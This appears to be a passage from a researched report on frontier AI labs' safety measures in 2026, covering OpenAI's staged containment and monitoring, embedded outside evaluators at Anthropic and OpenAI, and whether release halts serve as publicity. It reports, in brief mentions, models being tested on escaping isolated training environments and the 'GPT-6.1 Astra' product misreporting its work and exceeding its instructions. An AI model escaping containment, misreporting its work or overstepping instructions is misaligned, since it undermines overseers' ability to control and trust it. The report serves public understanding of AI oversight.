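On 18 November OpenAI published an account of the safeguards it had added since the break-in, the day after it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and in the week California sued it. EconoTimes describes what OpenAI requires at each stage, besides the safety reviews between them:

- During research, models train without live internet access. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to get out. If a model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically.
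- Before staff use a model elsewhere in the company, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors would catch it if it didn't.
- Before a public launch, staff run more tests and look through the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

OpenAI's central control system also stops output from frontier research models if the system itself fails. This is a sensible design because a fault doesn't leave the models running unwatched. OpenAI has accepted that the design will sometimes stop research unnecessarily.

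OpenAI employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident. If colleagues disagree, the matter goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint. An incident that would embarrass the company could stay private if the group sided with management.

OpenAI acknowledged that isolation alone can't contain its strongest models and didn't claim its new environments were impossible to breach. It also said demanding stronger evidence slows releases. How much it slows them is uncertain. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI added a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November, less than a week after its previous launch, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases.

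### Evaluators inside the labs

An outsider could check whether the company follows such rules. In September Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The evaluators would be able to watch a model during training and question the people who decide on its release.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less independent of the industry than a nonprofit like METR. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

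METR got its access in October. Six of its staff received company laptops, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

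The terms vary by evaluator. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Only METR has the highest level. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a lab they assess, and that it was talking to Hugging Face about joining.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure, while six people at a frontier lab would struggle just to read everything. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic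 but can't stop a launch.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, signed on 16 November, are narrower. They are short pilots. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than it had proposed. ITPro reports that Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

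thezvi welcomed the pilots but thought they broke Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them has the job of checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled asking colleagues why they were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised.

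OpenAI presented the pilots as the first phase and linked them to the White House accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge. OpenAI may give evaluators more access later, and Transluce expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. By the end of November, Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to keeping its word.

### Can a halt be an advertisement?

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. It released the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have since suspected that when a lab calls its model too dangerous, it is also boasting.

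The suspicion fits some of the 2026 cases. A warning that a model can break into well-protected systems is a good advertisement to anyone who wants to find weaknesses before attackers do. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI issued its warning about Astra in the same week that it publicized Astra's mathematics. Mythos Preview became famous partly because the public couldn't use it. In both cases the lab later supplied the model to customers it had chosen.

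The theory explains the GPT-6.1 Astra case much less well. OpenAI said publicly that a product meant to work unsupervised had misreported its work and exceeded its instructions, which was unlikely to attract business customers. The theory also doesn't fit well with halts that the labs initially kept quiet. Anthropic disclosed its training pauses only after most of that training had resumed, and OpenAI waited weeks to reveal that it had withdrawn the model behind its geometry result. A company seeking publicity from those decisions would have announced them sooner.

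A halt can be sincere and still impress investors, so it is more useful to ask what the company gave up. OpenAI's pauses in August and September stopped some of its most important training for about 25 days in total, in a year when it launched major models in June, September and November. OpenAI said publicly that pausing carried a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Altman has also said that OpenAI postponed its stock market listing to deal with safety concerns.

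None of this seems to have put the company in danger. In mid-November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had first asked, less than three months after disclosing its own pauses. Both companies kept strong models on sale throughout, so a delay hurt them less than it would have hurt a lab with nothing else to offer. In the threshold rule's terms, D was fairly low, and the break-in had made leaders more aware of how much a failure could hurt them. None of the known halts is a well-documented case of a lab that was losing customers to a rival and still held back the model it needed to recover.
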